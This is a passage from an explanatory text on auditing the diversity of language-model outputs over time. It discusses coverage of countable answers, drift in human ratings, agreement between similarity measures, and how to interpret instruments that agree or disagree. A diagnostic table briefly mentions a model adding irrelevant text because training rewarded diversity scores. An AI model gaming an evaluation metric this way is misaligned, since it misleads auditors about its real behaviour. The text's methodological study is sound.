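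| Generation 1 | 40, 10, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 3.7 | 7 of 7 |
| Generation 2 | 40, 12, 12, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 3.1 | 4 of 7 |

The effective number falls by 17% and coverage by 43%, so coverage better detects the loss of rare answers. But coverage needs a large sample. A book that the model names 1% of the time has about an even chance of appearing in 70 responses, so two of the three losses in this example could be due to chance. In 300 responses, the book has a 95% chance of appearing. Samples of that size are practical because each response is only a few words long.

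The auditor also needs a fixed list of accepted names. The first Harry Potter book, for instance, is *Philosopher's Stone* in Britain and *Sorcerer's Stone* in the United States, and counting these as two answers would overstate diversity.

Questions with only one correct answer are a useful control. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked in general terms for different responses, models gave about two different answers on average to such questions. If a new generation of models becomes more varied on both stories and simple facts, it may just have become less reliable.

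Countable questions leave out most of what a diversity audit is meant to measure. A model can name all seven books equally often and still give every story the same plot. A developer can also easily train a model to spread its answers over a short public list, which would raise coverage without making its stories more varied.

### Human ratings as a reference

People can judge plots and ideas directly, so their ratings are the natural reference for all of these measures. But human ratings also vary over time.

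In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University completed two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Each survey contained six research ideas from a language model and one idea from a published paper close to the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same in both surveys, but the researchers did not know it would be repeated. They rated every idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated eight separate qualities, including originality.

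The two ratings of the unchanged idea agreed only moderately. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone repeats their rating exactly, was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.76). A similar measure of agreement was 0.60 for originality, the quality closest to novelty. One researcher's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points for the change to clearly exceed the usual variation.

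Despite the paper's title, its evidence for a shift in one direction is weak. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The rise was statistically significant in only one of eight analyses, and that analysis excluded three researchers as outliers. The weight the researchers gave to each of the eight qualities did not change significantly. In the terms used for judges, the study shows considerable rerun noise and perhaps a small origin change.

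Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such a shift could make a system appear to improve when it had not. They used the first ratings to tune a system that selected ideas for the second survey, and the new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. They then subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, which turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points. They conclude that the improvement disappeared, but the confidence interval for the corrected result, −0.77 to 0.45, includes a gain of 0.29. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction added a lot of noise. To correct for changes in human raters, an auditor should have each person rate several anchors again.

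For human-labelled anchors, the auditor has to choose between old and new labels. Suppose people gave a set of anchors an average novelty score of 6.0 in 2026, and the judge used at the time gave the same average. In 2029, a new judge and a new group of people both give those anchors an average of 5.2. The new judge is 0.8 points stricter than the 2026 labels, but its average matches the 2029 labels.

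The auditor needs the 2026 labels to continue the old chart, because they preserve the standard people applied then. The 2029 labels are useful for checking whether the judge matches current opinion, but correcting the chart with them would mix the change in people's standards into the series. The auditor should keep both sets, with their dates.

Comparisons between two generations of models are safer when people rate archived and new outputs in the same session, in random order and without knowing which generation produced each one. A stricter mood among the raters then affects both generations alike. Raters can still score the older outputs lower if the ideas in them have since become familiar.

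### How far different measures agree

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 measures of similarity with human ratings of 90 pairs of responses. Three of eight participants rated each pair from 1 to 5, first for overall similarity. A day later, they separately rated similarity in meaning and in form, such as layout and sentence structure.

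Some of the measures compare wording. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. A measure called InfoMatch embeds each sentence separately and pairs it with the most similar sentence in the other response. These are some of the correlations with people's ratings:

| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
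|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| InfoMatch | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Whether both or neither use lists | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Similarity in length | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

No single measure did well on both meaning and form. Word overlap seems to have matched people's judgments of meaning better than embeddings of whole responses did, the reverse of what Jain and colleagues found. The two studies used different embedding models, prompts and questions, so neither result shows which measure is better in general. Qiu and colleagues also selected the pairs by embedding similarity and left out the most and least similar. A narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation, so this selection may have put the embedding measure at a disadvantage.

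The sample was small, and the confidence intervals for embeddings (0.22 to 0.59) and InfoMatch (0.46 to 0.72) overlap. The raters also disagreed about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Even an excellent measure could not correlate very highly with such noisy ratings of meaning.

The correlation between embedding and lexical scores also depends on the embedding model. On 500 pairs, the correlation with BLEU was 0.63 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 0.56 for a model from Jina and 0.48 for QZhou-Embedding. An auditor who switches embedding models could therefore see the two scores diverge even if the texts stay the same.

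Qiu and colleagues also found that measures can disagree about a trend. They took one open model per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families, and collected at least 30 usable responses per model to each of 279 prompts. The distance between different families' responses fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings of whole responses, but rose by 9.6% with InfoMatch, 3.2% with ROUGE-L and 1.2% with BLEU.

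InfoMatch and whole-response embeddings moved in opposite directions even though both used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the embedding model alone can't explain the disagreement. The families may have converged on the same general topics while choosing different details. Response length could also explain it, because the gap between families grew by 31.5%. A long response contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one, which lowers its InfoMatch score even if both make the same main point.

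The results were more consistent for repetition within a single model, which most diversity audits track. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's responses to the same prompt becoming more alike. The models also differed in size and design from year to year, so the study describes a trend but does not identify its cause.

### What agreement between instruments is worth

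An auditor can combine several instruments, such as an embedding model, a judge, a lexical measure, countable questions and a small human study, into a panel. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose there is an even chance that diversity has fallen. Each of two instruments reports a decline 80% of the time if there is one and 20% of the time if there isn't. If one instrument reports a decline, the probability that it is real is 80%. If both do and their errors are independent, the probability is

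$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\approx 94\%$$

If one instrument repeats the other's verdict half the time and is independent otherwise, the probability is 86%. If the two always give the same verdict, it is still 80%, and running both adds no information.

A similar rule applies to averages. If k equally noisy instruments have errors with a correlation of ρ between any two, their average is as precise as that of

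$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent instruments. Five instruments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and adding more could never bring the total above 2.

Embedding models and judges may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same web pages or if one model wrote training data for the other. Research on preference leakage suggests that even models from different companies can have similar preferences. Pooling led almost all embedding models to the wrong answer about the image generator DiT, so counting their votes would only have made that answer look more certain.

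A lexical measure shares no weights with an embedding model, but the two can still make the same errors. Both react if an auditor accidentally changes the sampling temperature, or if a new model generation starts every answer with the same polite phrase. The auditor can estimate how correlated their errors are by scoring anchor collections with known numbers of ideas. If both instruments overrate the diversity of the same collections, their agreement on new outputs is weaker evidence that the scores are correct.

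When the instruments disagree, the pattern can narrow down the explanation:

| Change between two generations | Explanations it leaves open | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding score down, lexical score flat | The model repeats ideas in fresh wording, or the embedding model changed or handles the new texts badly | Score both generations with one embedding version, and have people compare some answers |
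| Lexical score down, embedding score flat | The model uses more templates or writes longer answers, or the embedding model overlooks a real loss | Cut the texts to equal length and compare the ideas by hand |
| Both scores down | The outputs narrowed, or a change in sampling settings or a stock phrase affected both | Check the settings and remove the stock phrase |
| Both scores up, quality down | The model adds irrelevant text, perhaps because training rewarded diversity | Read a sample and find out whether the developer trained on a similar score |
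| Both scores flat, coverage of countable answers down | The model lost rare answers, or the change is specific to these questions | Collect more responses to both kinds of prompt |
| Diversity scores flat, novelty rating down | The ideas are equally varied but more familiar, or the judge became stricter or knows later publications | Have both judge versions score the archive |
| Automatic scores down, human ratings flat | The instruments share an error, the raters' standards changed, or people miss a real loss | Have people rate both generations in one session |
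| Everything flat | Nothing changed, or no instrument covers what did | Add a test for the missing feature, such as story endings |

The auditor should decide in advance which instruments will count as evidence and how large a change matters, as with the choice of a linking function. Each extra instrument adds another chance of a false alarm, and an auditor could use the table to explain almost any outcome.
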